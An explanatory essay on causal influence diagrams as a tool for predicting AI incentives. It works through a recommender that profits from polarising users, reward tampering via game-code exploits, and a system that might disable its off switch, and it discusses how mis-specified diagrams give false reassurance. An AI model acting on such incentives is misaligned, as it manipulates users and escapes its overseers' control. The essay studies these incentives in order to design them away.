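# Causal models of agents in machine learning safety, and how mis-specified models mislead

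## What a causal influence diagram is and why safety researchers draw one

A causal influence diagram is a graph of one agent's decision problem. Each node stands for a variable, and each arrow for a direct influence of one variable on another. The shape of a node shows whether the agent chooses the variable, tries to maximise it, or does neither. Decision analysts devised the original influence diagram in the 1970s to help people make choices. AI safety researchers use the causal version to try to predict from a system's design, before anyone trains it, what the system will try to influence.

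*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses the example of a content recommender. Its designers want it to pick posts that suit each user's interests, so they train it to maximise clicks. They do not want it to show polarising posts that change users to make their clicks easier to predict. The objective does not include users' opinions, but a system trained on it might still learn to shift them if doing so increases clicks.

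### The causal model underneath

The simplest version of the recommender has three variables. D is the post the system shows, either political or apolitical. O is the user's opinion after reading it, and U is the number of clicks. Arrows run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U, because a post can attract clicks by being interesting or by changing what the user thinks.

The arrows alone give the structure of the interaction and no quantities. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, therefore keep two words apart: a graph has only nodes and arrows, while a model also specifies how each variable depends on its direct causes. A structural causal model does this with one function per variable:

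D = f_D(ε_D)
O = f_O(D, ε_O)
U = f_U(D, O, ε_U)

Each ε is a noise term representing whatever the modeller left out, such as the user's mood or the time of day. All the randomness comes from these terms, which are independent of one another. Given their values, the functions determine everything else, so a probability distribution over the noise yields a distribution over posts, opinions and clicks.

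The model is causal because it also covers changes made from outside. The intervention do(D = political) replaces the function f_D with the constant "political" and leaves the other two functions unchanged. Opinion and clicks then follow from the new value. Intervening differs from observing that a post happened to be political. If a recommender sends political posts mainly to people who already enjoy them, its logs will show many clicks on those posts, partly because of who received them. An intervention removes the link between the post and whatever normally determines it, so only the effect of the post remains.

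Interventions also show which way an arrow points. Setting O from outside changes the clicks but not the post. In the conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) define A as a cause of B if an externally generated change to A would also change B. A is a direct cause, relative to a chosen set of variables, if changing A would still change B with every other variable in the set held fixed. Adding a variable to the set can therefore turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

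A soft intervention replaces a function with another function instead of a constant. For example, replacing f_O with some g_O could represent a user whose opinion depends less on the post.

A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened. Suppose a user saw a political post, her views hardened, and she clicked. Would she have clicked if the post had been apolitical? To answer this, we first use the observed facts to narrow down the noise terms. For example, this user is evidently easy to provoke. We then set D to "apolitical" and recompute O and U with the same noise.

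*Agent Incentives* uses a more elaborate, nested counterfactual, U_{O_d}. The user sees the post she would normally see, but holds the opinion she would have had after seeing some other post d. Post d therefore affects clicks only through her opinion, which isolates the route the designers worry about. The definition of an instrumental control incentive in the next section relies on this counterfactual.

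These three kinds of question form a hierarchy set out by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) summarises what each level requires. Predictions require only a joint distribution, which observational data can supply, while interventions require arrows that are truly causal, and counterfactuals require the deterministic functions themselves. The statistician Dawid (2014) prefers an account of causality built on decision theory, without deterministic functions or potential responses (the values a variable would take under interventions), and considers it simpler both philosophically and mathematically. His preference is understandable, since no experiment can show the same user two different posts on the same occasion. But anyone who adopts his account cannot use the nested counterfactual in the form just given.

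### Handing one variable to an agent

Deleting f_D turns the causal model into a decision problem in which D has no function until an agent supplies one. Everitt and colleagues call the result a structural causal influence model. It consists of the diagram, the remaining functions and the noise distribution.

The function the agent supplies is its policy, π. It maps whatever the agent observes, plus some noise if the agent randomises, to a value of D. Inserting π in place of f_D restores an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can compute expectations and intervene as before. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected utility, E_π[U]. If the diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum.

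The tutorial by Carey and colleagues does the same with a garden example. Its causal network has a probability of rain, a probability that the sprinkler runs given the rain, and a probability of green grass given both. The influence diagram changes only the sprinkler probability, replacing it with the words "Agent decides".

The diagram now contains three types of node. A decision node, usually a square, is a variable the agent sets. A utility node, usually a diamond, is a variable whose expected value the agent maximises. Everything else is a chance node, drawn round, and in the three-variable recommender the only one is O. (*Agent Incentives* uses the term "structure node" for the same thing.)

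Arrows into a decision node are information links, usually dotted, that show what the agent knows when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in the 2019 paper with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best recommendation depends on how active the person is, but the system cannot measure activity. Its policy can use only the step count from a fitness tracker, so the diagram has a dotted arrow from step count to recommendation and none from activity.

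Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can be drawn the same way. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw a single step of it. An initial state and an action influence the next state, which determines the reward, and an information link runs from the initial state to the action. The action is the decision and the reward is the utility. For a longer task, the modeller can treat the choice of the whole policy as one decision, so the theorems in *Agent Incentives* cover a good deal of machine learning even though they apply only to diagrams with a single decision.

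The diagram describes the behaviour that the objective favours. Using it to predict what a trained system will do also requires assuming that training produces a policy close to optimal, and real training may stop well short of that.

### What the graph shows about information

Much of the theory uses only the graph, without functions or probabilities. The main tool is d-separation, a rule for telling when one variable can carry no information about another, given what one already knows. To apply it, one traces the paths between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and then checks whether each is open or blocked.

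Adding two more variables to the recommender example shows how this works. B is the user's opinion before reading, and M is the system's estimate of B. B influences both M and the later opinion O. The system sees M when it picks a post, so an information link runs from M to D.

A *chain* runs from B through M to D. The user's earlier opinion affects which post she gets only through the estimate. Someone who knows M can't predict the post any better by also learning B, so conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path.

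The arrows from B to M and O form a *fork*. The estimate (M) and the later opinion (O) are correlated because the earlier opinion (B) influences both, and conditioning on B blocks this path too. M and O are also connected through the post (D), which the estimate influences and which in turn influences the later opinion. Separating M and O completely requires conditioning on both B and D.

In *a collider*, two arrows meet at one variable, as the arrows from B and D do at O. Colliders work the opposite way, because the path is blocked until one conditions on the variable in the middle. Suppose, for this example only, that the system picks posts at random, so the user's earlier opinion and the post are unrelated. But if she holds extreme views after reading an apolitical post, she probably held them before. Knowing O therefore makes B and D informative about each other. Knowing U would do the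 same, but more weakly, because clicks are an effect of O.

If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent in every model that fits the graph. If a path is open, they are dependent in at least one such model, but perhaps not in the one being studied. A graph can therefore prove independence but not dependence, and the incentive criteria in the next section have the same limitation. In the fitness example, a walking-distance estimate computed purely from the step count is d-separated from fitness once the system sees the step count, so an optimal policy can ignore the estimate whatever the model's parameters are.

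D-separation concerns correlations, which do not determine the causal structure. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives two diagrams that yield the same joint distribution under every policy, although only one has an arrow from a variable X to the utility. If X really does affect the utility, only that diagram represents the agent's incentives correctly. Similarly, if a user's opinion followed the recommender's post exactly, no one could tell from logs of posts, opinions and clicks whether the clicks depend on the opinion or directly on the post. One would have to change the opinion by some other means and see whether the clicks changed. Earlier work on influence diagrams often accepted a weaker condition, under which only the variables downstream of a decision have to respect causal order, and Everitt and colleagues reject it for this reason. They concede that modellers must then know the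 causal relationships, but they think this is easier in machine learning than elsewhere, because many of those relationships follow from how the designers built the system. That is plausible for the link from clicks to reward, but less so for the link from posts to opinions, which depends on people.

### More than one agent

A game graph extends the diagram to any number of agents and uses colours to show which agent each decision and utility belongs to. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* gives an example with a store and a customer. The store knows its stock level and chooses between full price and half price. The customer knows the price and how much he wants the product, and chooses whether to buy. There is no arrow from the customer's desire for the product to the store's profit, because his desire affects the store only through his choice of whether to buy.

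The store cannot work out its optimal policy alone, because the value of a price depends on how the customer reacts to it. Once the customer sees the price, his best choice depends only on that price and on how much he wants the product, so we can solve his decision first and then the store's. In other games, the agents' optimal policies depend on each other, so no agent's decision can be solved first. A best response is a policy that maximises one agent's expected utility while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others.

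A game can have several equilibria, and a prediction then depends on which one the agents reach. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask questions about all of them, such as whether setting X to some value would raise an agent's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

### From decision aid to forecast

Influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees, which branch at every choice and every chance event. Their founding paper, reprinted that year as *Influence Diagrams*, presented the diagram as one that a computer could process and a person without mathematical training could read. That person used the diagram to make their own decision, so nobody needed a test to identify the decision-maker.

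In a 2005 retrospective note, also titled *Influence diagrams*, Pearl argued that the original version had only a mild influence on automated reasoning because it lacked the formal underpinning that makes graphical models useful for computation. Other researchers supplied parts of the missing theory. *Agent Incentives* credits Dawid with the "functional influence diagram" of 2002, an informal forerunner of the model described above, with functions for everything except the decisions. Koller and Milch (2001) extended the diagrams to several players in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. Their interest was largely computational. The graph shows which decisions a player has to take into account when optimising a given decision, so a large game can be broken into smaller ones that are easier to solve. Hammond and colleagues later gave these multi-agent diagrams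 a causal interpretation.

The purpose changed with the 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues. They took the position of an outsider who wants to know what an optimiser will do, and asked which variables the optimiser would gain from observing and which it would gain from controlling. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, who went on to lead this work, founded a working group on causal incentives in late 2020, according to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Carey then worked. The group's members were concerned about systems that resist correction, manipulate their users or interfere with their own training.

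Other researchers have since used the method. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists applications to reward tampering, where a system alters its own reward function, and to definitions of honesty, deception and manipulation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a trained system to report what it knows, with the same chance, decision and utility nodes as in 2019.

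### Who marks the nodes

Influence diagrams were used to help people make decisions, and the decision node was the one part nobody could get wrong. Safety researchers now use them to predict what a machine will do, so the decision and utility nodes are claims about the machine that could be wrong. The modeller still marks these nodes by hand.

The causal graph does not determine where the marks belong. In the sprinkler example, one garden might have a sprinkler wired to a rain sensor, and another a gardener who looks at the sky and wants green grass. Both can have the same arrows and even the same probabilities. Only the second contains a decision in the sense the theory needs, because the gardener would water differently if water started to harm the grass, whereas the wired sprinkler would not. In a footnote, the 2019 paper connects this difference with two of the three stances that the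 philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished for explaining behaviour. A causal graph can represent the physical stance, which explains a system by its mechanics, and an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance, which explains it by its goals. The footnote gives no rule for when to move from one to the other.

The recommender has the same problem. If the site shows the newest post first, D still influences O and O still influences U, so the causal graph from the start of this section remains correct. But a modeller who draws D as a square and U as a diamond will find a path from the decision through the user's opinion to the utility, and may conclude that the system has an incentive to manipulate its users, even though it isn't optimising anything. The opposite error is just as easy to make and more dangerous. A modeller who draws a learning component as a chance node will find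 no incentives there.

The formal theory cannot reveal either mistake, because its definitions start from a graph whose nodes already have types. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly calls the analysis descriptive because it takes a causal graph as given and derives the incentives from it. Near the end of *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues, who founded the field, list a clearer semantics for decision and utility nodes as remaining work.

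Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) put the complaint more bluntly in *Discovering Agents*, which Everitt co-authored. They write that the causal model is often "just assumed by the modeler without much justification", and that errors in the model can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. A theorem about a diagram with the wrong marks is still valid, but it does not apply to the system the diagram was supposed to represent.

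## Reading incentives off a finished diagram

We assume for now that the diagram is right, both in its arrows and in the nodes marked as decision and utility. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable in such a diagram can have. Value of information is what the agent would gain from being able to observe the variable before choosing, and value of control is what it would gain from being able to set the variable directly. The other two properties describe how the agent uses abilities it already has. There is a response incentive if its decision depends on the variable, and an instrumental control incentive if its decision affects its utility through the variable. The definitions use optimal policies or expected utility, but for diagrams with a single decision, the graph alone is enough to test for each property.

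### What a grade predictor gains from knowing

In their first example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat students differently because of race or gender. In the diagram, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of her education, and her education influences her grade at university. By assumption, gender has no effect on the grade. The model's inputs are her high school and her gender. Its decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

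Let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. A variable X has value of information if

V*(without the link X → D) < V*(with the link X → D).

Adding or removing the link changes none of the model's functions, because the model assigns no function to the decision. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, because a link from one of them back to the decision would form a loop.

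The graphical test uses d-separation. It adds a link from X to the decision if there isn't one, conditions on the decision and everything else the agent observes, and checks for an open path from X to a utility node that the decision can influence. If there is an open path, X is a *requisite* observation and the graph *admits* value of information for X, meaning X has value of information in at least one model that fits the graph. If there is no open path, X is nonrequisite and has no value of information in any model that fits.

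The high school passes the test because the chain from school through education and grade to accuracy stays open. Gender fails because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. The first runs through the prediction, which the test conditions on. The second runs from gender into the prediction, back to the school, and on through the grade to accuracy. The prediction is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path there, but conditioning on the school closes it again. Race also fails, because it is connected to the grade only through the school. Adding race to a predictor that already uses the school would not improve its accuracy.

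### Responding to a variable the model never sees

Race may still affect the predictions. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X changes the decision in at least one case, that is, if D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some value x and some setting ε of the noise. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In a plain-language account on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues add that the intervention comes after the agent has fixed its policy. The agent therefore cannot choose a new policy in response to the change in X, but its existing policy may produce a different decision.

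A graph admits a response incentive on X exactly when its *minimal reduction* contains a directed path from X to the decision. The minimal reduction is the graph with every information link from a nonrequisite observation removed.

For the grade predictor, the reduction removes the link from gender and keeps the link from high school. That leaves a path from race through high school to the predicted grade, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. Every optimal predictor might therefore have predicted a different grade for a student if her race, and with it her school, had been different, even though none takes race as an input.

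This connects to a definition of fairness from earlier work by Kusner and colleagues. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if, for any student with observed features pa and attribute a, changing the attribute to a′ would leave the distribution of decisions as it is:

Pr(D_{a′} = d | pa, a) = Pr(D = d | pa, a).

Everitt and colleagues prove that an attribute has a response incentive exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair towards it. A weaker condition, that the attribute is a causal ancestor of the decision, shows only that unfairness is possible. Race and gender both meet the weaker condition, but only race has a response incentive. An optimal predictor might therefore discriminate by gender, but doing so would not make it more accurate.

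Their remedy is to stop showing the model the high school. The verdicts then change as follows.

| Variable | Value of information, school shown | Response incentive, school shown | Value of information, school hidden | Response incentive, school hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |

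Once the school is hidden, the predictions no longer respond to race, but race becomes useful information about the grade. If another input correlates with race, the predictor has an incentive to use that input as a substitute for race. Hiding the school may also make the predictions less accurate, since the school has value of information.

All these verdicts depend on the utility node as well as the arrows among the other variables. Everitt and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with the admissions figures at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagined two universities that see only an applicant's choice of department. One uses it to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other to skew the student body towards one gender. The causal path from gender through department to admission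 is the same in both, but gender has value of information only for the second university, because its utility depends on the gender of the students it admits. An outsider might not be able to tell the two apart. They argue that the distinction is easier to make in machine learning, because the developers know which objective they are training the system on.

### Why the tests work

A graphical test is sound if every incentive it rules out is absent from all models that fit the graph, and complete if every incentive it doesn't rule out occurs in at least one such model. No test that uses only the graph can do better than one that is both sound and complete.

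Removing the nonrequisite links is safe because at least one optimal policy ignores them. If any optimal policy is altered so that it always acts as if the nonrequisite observations had some fixed value, its expected utility stays the same, because those observations carry no information about the utility beyond what the decision and the other observations supply. Removing several nonrequisite links at once is also safe. When two sensors always give the same reading, each is redundant given the other, but removing both would lose the reading. The graphical test counts both as requisite because each has an open path to the thing it measures.

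Soundness for response incentives follows in one more step. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, the altered policy is optimal and does not respond to X. A response incentive on X requires every optimal policy to respond to X, so there is no response incentive on X.

To prove that the test is complete, Everitt and colleagues have to construct a model in which the incentive appears. In a simple example, a coin is worth +1 or −1, and an agent earns the coin's value multiplied by its own choice of +1 or −1, so it earns 1 whenever it matches the coin. Its only observation is the coin's value multiplied by X. X is normally 1, so an optimal policy copies the observation. Setting X to 0 makes the observation 0 whatever the coin's value. If the agent still made all the same choices, it would be matching a coin it had no information about, which is impossible. Every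 optimal policy must therefore respond to X. The proof fits functions of this kind to any graph that passes the test. Where the information arrives through colliders, the agent has to multiply several observations together to recover the coin's value.

The same construction proves completeness for value of information. This does not follow from the completeness of d-separation, because an open path shows only that X may carry information about the utility, and that information may not help the agent choose. If a public holiday raises clicks on every post equally, knowing the date helps to predict clicks but not to pick a post. Everitt and colleagues believe theirs is the first correct proof. A 1999 attempt used a slightly different condition which, read literally, would miss the value of knowing the high school.

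### Wanting control and having it

Value of control asks what the agent would gain from choosing the function that determines X, as well as its own policy. Writing g for the new function, X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g].

The graph allows an agent to gain from controlling X exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. If the path runs through the decision, the benefit of controlling X is better information. The fitness system from the previous section would gain from raising the user's physical activity, which improves fitness directly, and from updating the tracker's firmware, because a more accurate step count leads to better recommendations. It would gain nothing from improving the walking-distance estimate, which an optimal policy ignores.

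A system can have an incentive to observe a variable without having an incentive to control it. In the same example, Everitt and colleagues add a variable for dirty gym clothes. Seeing the clothes would give the system information about the user's activity, but dirtying them without exercise would not make the user fitter.

Value of control does not depend on whether the agent can influence the variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues argue in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that this overstates incentives. For example, a chess program would always gain from its opponent resigning immediately, even when it has no way to cause this. In the recommender, every variable except the decision has potential value of control, including the opinions the user held before the system showed her anything.

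An instrumental control incentive adds the missing requirement. It uses the nested counterfactual from the previous section, U_{X_d}, which is the utility that results when X takes the value it would have had under an alternative decision d while everything else proceeds as normal. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy π* and for some observations pa and some alternative d,

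E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues picture this by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive applies to X if the first copy affects the utility.

The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. X can be the utility node itself. The criterion is sound because the decision cannot affect X without a directed path from the decision to X, and X cannot affect the utility without a directed path from X to a utility node. To show completeness, let the decision be 0 or 1 and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces the utility to 0.

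### The recommender in numbers

Suppose the recommender chooses between a calm post and a polarising one, and its utility is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A calm post leaves the user moderate. A polarising post makes her extreme with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves her moderate. A moderate user clicks on a calm post with probability 0.5 and on a polarising one with probability 0.4. An extreme user clicks on a polarising post with probability 0.9. The expected clicks are:

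Calm: 0.5
Polarising: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

The optimal policy is to show the polarising post, which the user clicks with probability 0.8. If she saw that post but held the opinion she would have had after the calm one, she would be moderate and would click with probability 0.4. Because the two probabilities differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

Polarising content earns 0.30 more than calm content overall. With opinion held at moderate, it earns 0.10 less, but its effect on opinion adds 0.40. The system shows people content they like less because that content shifts their opinions in a way that makes them click more.

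Opinion also has value of control here. If the system could set opinions directly, it could make every user extreme and earn 0.9 instead of 0.80.

An instrumental control incentive need not lead to manipulation, because its definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ. Suppose instead that extreme users lose interest in the site and click on any post with probability 0.3. The polarising post then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the calm post is optimal. Showing the calm post to a user with the opinion that the polarising post would have produced gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34 instead of 0.5. The incentive on opinion remains, but it now favours leaving users moderate. The graph is the same in both cases, so readers cannot use it to tell them apart.

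### Cutting the path

A designer can remove the incentive by cutting either half of the path from decision to opinion to clicks. Everitt and colleagues cut the second half. They reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so her later opinion no longer influences the reward.

With the first set of numbers, the original user is moderate. The predicted clicks are 0.5 for the calm post and 0.4 for the polarising one, so the system chooses the calm post. The incentive on opinion is gone, but the incentive on predicted clicks remains, so the system still picks posts that people like. The change lowers the company's real clicks from 0.80 to 0.50. It also works only if the predictions are for the original user, and a model trained on users whom earlier posts have already changed may not provide such predictions.

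In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) changes the reward to the clicks the user would have given if she had first viewed inert content that did not change her preferences. These clicks are counterfactual, and no experiment can measure them without further assumptions, because real users click according to the preferences they actually have. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues on inferring such clicks from gradual shifts in behaviour, under assumptions about how preferences change.

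A question-answering system rewarded for correct answers has an incentive to influence the world through its answers. If a trusted system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, for example, investors may flee and make the prediction true. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues analyse a fix by Stuart Armstrong, the counterfactual oracle, which tosses a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and sets the reward. The answer can therefore affect the world only when the reward does not depend on it.

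### Influence without an incentive to control

The redesigned recommender still affects opinions, because the arrow from post to opinion remains. Suppose moderate users click on polarising posts with probability 0.6 instead of the original 0.4. The predicted clicks are now 0.6 for the polarising post and 0.5 for the calm one, so the system shows the polarising post, and 80% of its users become extreme. The system has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, because opinion doesn't affect the reward, but the harm to users is the same as if it had one.

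Carey's *impact incentive* covers this case. It compares the optimal policies with a baseline policy, such as always showing the calm post. There is an incentive to impact X if the average distance between X and its baseline value exceeds a chosen threshold under every optimal policy. The graph admits an impact incentive whenever X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. They need not lie on the same path, so the redesigned recommender still fails this test.

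He also discusses intent, which is present when influencing X is the reason for choosing one policy over another. In one version, the system intends to influence X if the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative without that influence. Under the original objective and numbers, the polarising post earns 0.4 without its effect on opinion, less than the calm post's 0.5, so the system intends to change opinions. If the polarising post earned 0.6 without that effect, it would still beat the calm post, so there would be no intent. There would still be an instrumental control incentive, because 0.6 differs from the 0.84 the post earns with the effect. Both properties have the same graphical test, so the numbers are needed to tell them apart.

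The right remedy depends on whether the designers want to prevent manipulation or any change in users' opinions. Rewarding predicted clicks removes the incentive to manipulate, but it lets opinions drift. Carey thinks this can be desirable, since people also discover new interests. Rewarding predicted clicks is safe only if opinions are robust to the system's accidental influence, and he leaves open when that holds. The alternative, an impact measure, penalizes the distance between the user's opinion and a baseline. It suits cases where the designers want the system to actively prevent a change, for example by suppressing content from political extremists. However, the penalty makes the system's utility depend on the user's opinion, which creates an instrumental control incentive on that opinion.

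### What a verdict covers

When a graph admits an incentive, some set of numbers that fits the graph produces it, but the actual system may have different numbers. Suppose posts can move users between mild and moderate views but never make them extreme, and only extreme users click more. Posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so both arrows belong in the graph. But no post gains clicks by changing an opinion, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though the graph admits one.

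A verdict of no incentive is much stronger, because it holds for all numbers that fit the graph, but it depends entirely on the graph being right. Suppose a modeller assumes that clicks depend only on the post and leaves out the arrow from opinion to clicks. The test then finds no path through opinion and rules out the incentive, even though the real system gets half of its 0.80 clicks by changing opinions. An extra arrow creates a path that does not exist in reality, which leads to a false alarm and perhaps an unnecessary redesign. For safety work, the false reassurance from a missing arrow is worse, so when in doubt it is usually better to draw the arrow.

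Information links are an exception, because wrongly adding one can give false reassurance. An added link can make other observations redundant. In the table above, race has value of information when the school is hidden from the predictor but not when it is shown. A modeller who wrongly believes that the predictor sees the school will conclude that the predictor has no use for race.

Reversing an arrow can also hide an incentive. In an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, a man decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast. The weather influences the forecast, which influences his decision, so there can be a response incentive on the weather. If the arrow were drawn from forecast to weather instead, the diagram would have no directed path from the weather to his decision and so no response incentive, even though both versions can fit the same observed data.

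Value of control overstates what the agent can do, but it offers some protection when a diagram is missing an arrow out of the decision. Everitt and colleagues noted in the 2019 paper that, where a model only approximates reality, an agent may find a way to influence a variable its designers thought was out of reach. They cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in *Super Mario* makes the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own reward. A diagram without an arrow from the moves to the reward function shows no instrumental control incentive on the reward function, but it still shows value of control. A designer can protect the variables that have value of control.

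Everitt and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The tests cannot compare the strength of incentives, so they give the same result whether changing opinions gains 0.001 clicks or 0.40. The modeller has to know the causal structure. Causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in the diagrams, as when users grow wary of a site and its posts stop affecting them. The yes-or-no result also leaves out the direction of a response. Designers want a system to respond to its off switch, but a system that responded by disabling the switch would also satisfy the definition of a response incentive.

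With several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on the policy at another. Carey gives the example of a lock that opens only when both digits are 9. An agent that has set the first digit to 9 has an incentive to control the second, but if it has set the first to 8, the second no longer matters. The single-decision tests can still rule incentives out if all the other decisions are treated as chance nodes. If a test then finds no incentive, there is none under any policy at the other decisions. Incentives are even harder to identify when there are other agents, because they may change their policies in response.

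Even with a single decision, the incentives read off a diagram can depend on how the modeller describes the system. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example based on Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the reward it can expect from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller marks the reward as the utility, a path runs from the action through the next state of the environment to the reward, and the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the modeller marks the estimate as the utility instead, the next state is not on the path from the action to the utility, and any effect on it counts as a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, which may influence its environment in ways finely tuned to the reward whichever diagram the modeller chooses.

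## Choosing the variables and the level of detail

Kenton and colleagues devised algorithms that use experiments to work out which variables in a causal diagram are decisions or utilities. The algorithms can label only the variables on a list that a person has drawn up, and a different list can produce different labels.

The method uses two kinds of variable. An object-level variable is an ordinary quantity in a single episode, such as the post a user sees or whether she clicks. Each one has a mechanism variable, which fixes how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a click is the function from the post and the user's opinion to the chance of clicking. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule, the agent's policy for that decision. Roughly, a variable is a decision if its mechanism adapts to what happens downstream, and a utility if a decision adapts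 to it for its own sake.

### What makes a variable usable

Every variable should matter to the question, either as a means of influence or as something valuable in itself. A recommender diagram with only posts and clicks correctly shows that posts influence clicks, but incentive tests cannot be applied to users' opinions because the diagram has no node for them. A reader may wrongly take the lack of a result as reassuring.

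The modeller must also specify how to measure and set each variable. Suppose a modeller scores users' politics from moderate to extreme without recording whether they lean left or right. Setting the score to "extreme" could then mean moving a user to the far left or to the far right. If far-left users click on a post with probability 0.9 and far-right users with probability 0.1, the intervention's effect on clicks depends on which way the experimenter moves the user.

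Total cholesterol has the same defect when treated as a cause of heart disease, because it adds together two kinds of cholesterol with different effects. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out that the ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error, so a better experiment would not remove it. According to *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, total cholesterol might still be a suitable variable for a disease that depends only on the total.

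The same rule applies to mechanisms, which are usually harder to set. An experimenter could change how opinions respond to posts by altering a population of simulated users and retraining the recommender on them. If she instead changes one user's opinion in one session and the recommender's policy stays the same, she still doesn't know whether the policy depends on how opinions form.

The values of a variable must cover every possibility without overlapping. Suppose a modeller sorts a chatbot's answers into "complies" and "refuses". Neither value fits an answer that looks helpful but leaves out the useful part. If she omits such answers, the best policy in her model may differ from the best policy available to the real system, and her conclusions about incentives will then apply to the wrong policy. Overlapping values make interventions ambiguous. If the possible values for a post are "political"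 and "polarising", setting the post to "political" leaves open whether it is also polarising.

Kenton and colleagues take one more rule from Halpern and Hitchcock's *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), which is that variables must be logically independent, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another. A diagram with both "number of clicks" and "clicked at least once" breaks this rule. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds the arrows by varying one variable while holding all the others fixed, which here would require a user who clicked five times and never clicked. A simulator might return a number for that impossible case anyway, and the modeller would then draw a causal arrow between variables that are related only by arithmetic. A variable computed from others is acceptable if the computation is a step in the system that someone could change. For example, a diagram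 can include the reward a program calculates from clicks, because a programmer could overwrite it.

Confusing a mechanism with an object-level variable also causes errors. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a human can override. They drew the agent's policy as a decision node with an information link from the override, so a reader could conclude that the agent sees each override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues redrew the diagram so that the decision depends only on the current state. They showed the decision rule separately, and it can still adapt to the general pattern of overrides.

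### Three diagrams of one thermometer

Even a list of variables that follows all these rules does not settle how to label them. Kenton and colleagues show this with an example in which a designer draws a blueprint (B), a workshop builds a thermometer (T) from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not (C).

When the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the reading, the blueprint is the decision node, because the designer would draw it differently if the workshop read blueprints by another convention or if people measured temperature on another scale. She cares about the thermometer only because it affects the reading, so the thermometer is a chance node and correctness is the utility node.

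A second modeller leaves the blueprint out of the model. If the scale changes, the workshop produces a different thermometer, so in this model the thermometer looks like a decision aimed at correct readings.

A third modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out correctness. The blueprint still adapts to how the workshop reads it, but no variable further downstream in the diagram explains why, so the thermometer itself looks like the goal.

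| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Utility | Label of the thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness | Chance |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness | Decision |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer | Utility |

The first two diagrams seem to disagree about whether the thermometer's mechanism responds to the scale. But "the thermometer's mechanism" refers to a different quantity in each:

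P(T) = Σ_b P(T | B = b) P(B = b)

In the full diagram, the mechanism is P(T | B), the way the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers. Without the blueprint, it is P(T), the overall distribution of thermometers. Suppose the workshop builds the kind of thermometer in the blueprint, Celsius or Fahrenheit, 98% of the time and the other kind 2% of the time. When the country switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the designer changes her blueprint, and the workshop still follows it 98% of the time. Both diagrams are correct, because P(T | B) stays the same while P(T) changes, with the share of Celsius thermometers falling from 98% to 2%.

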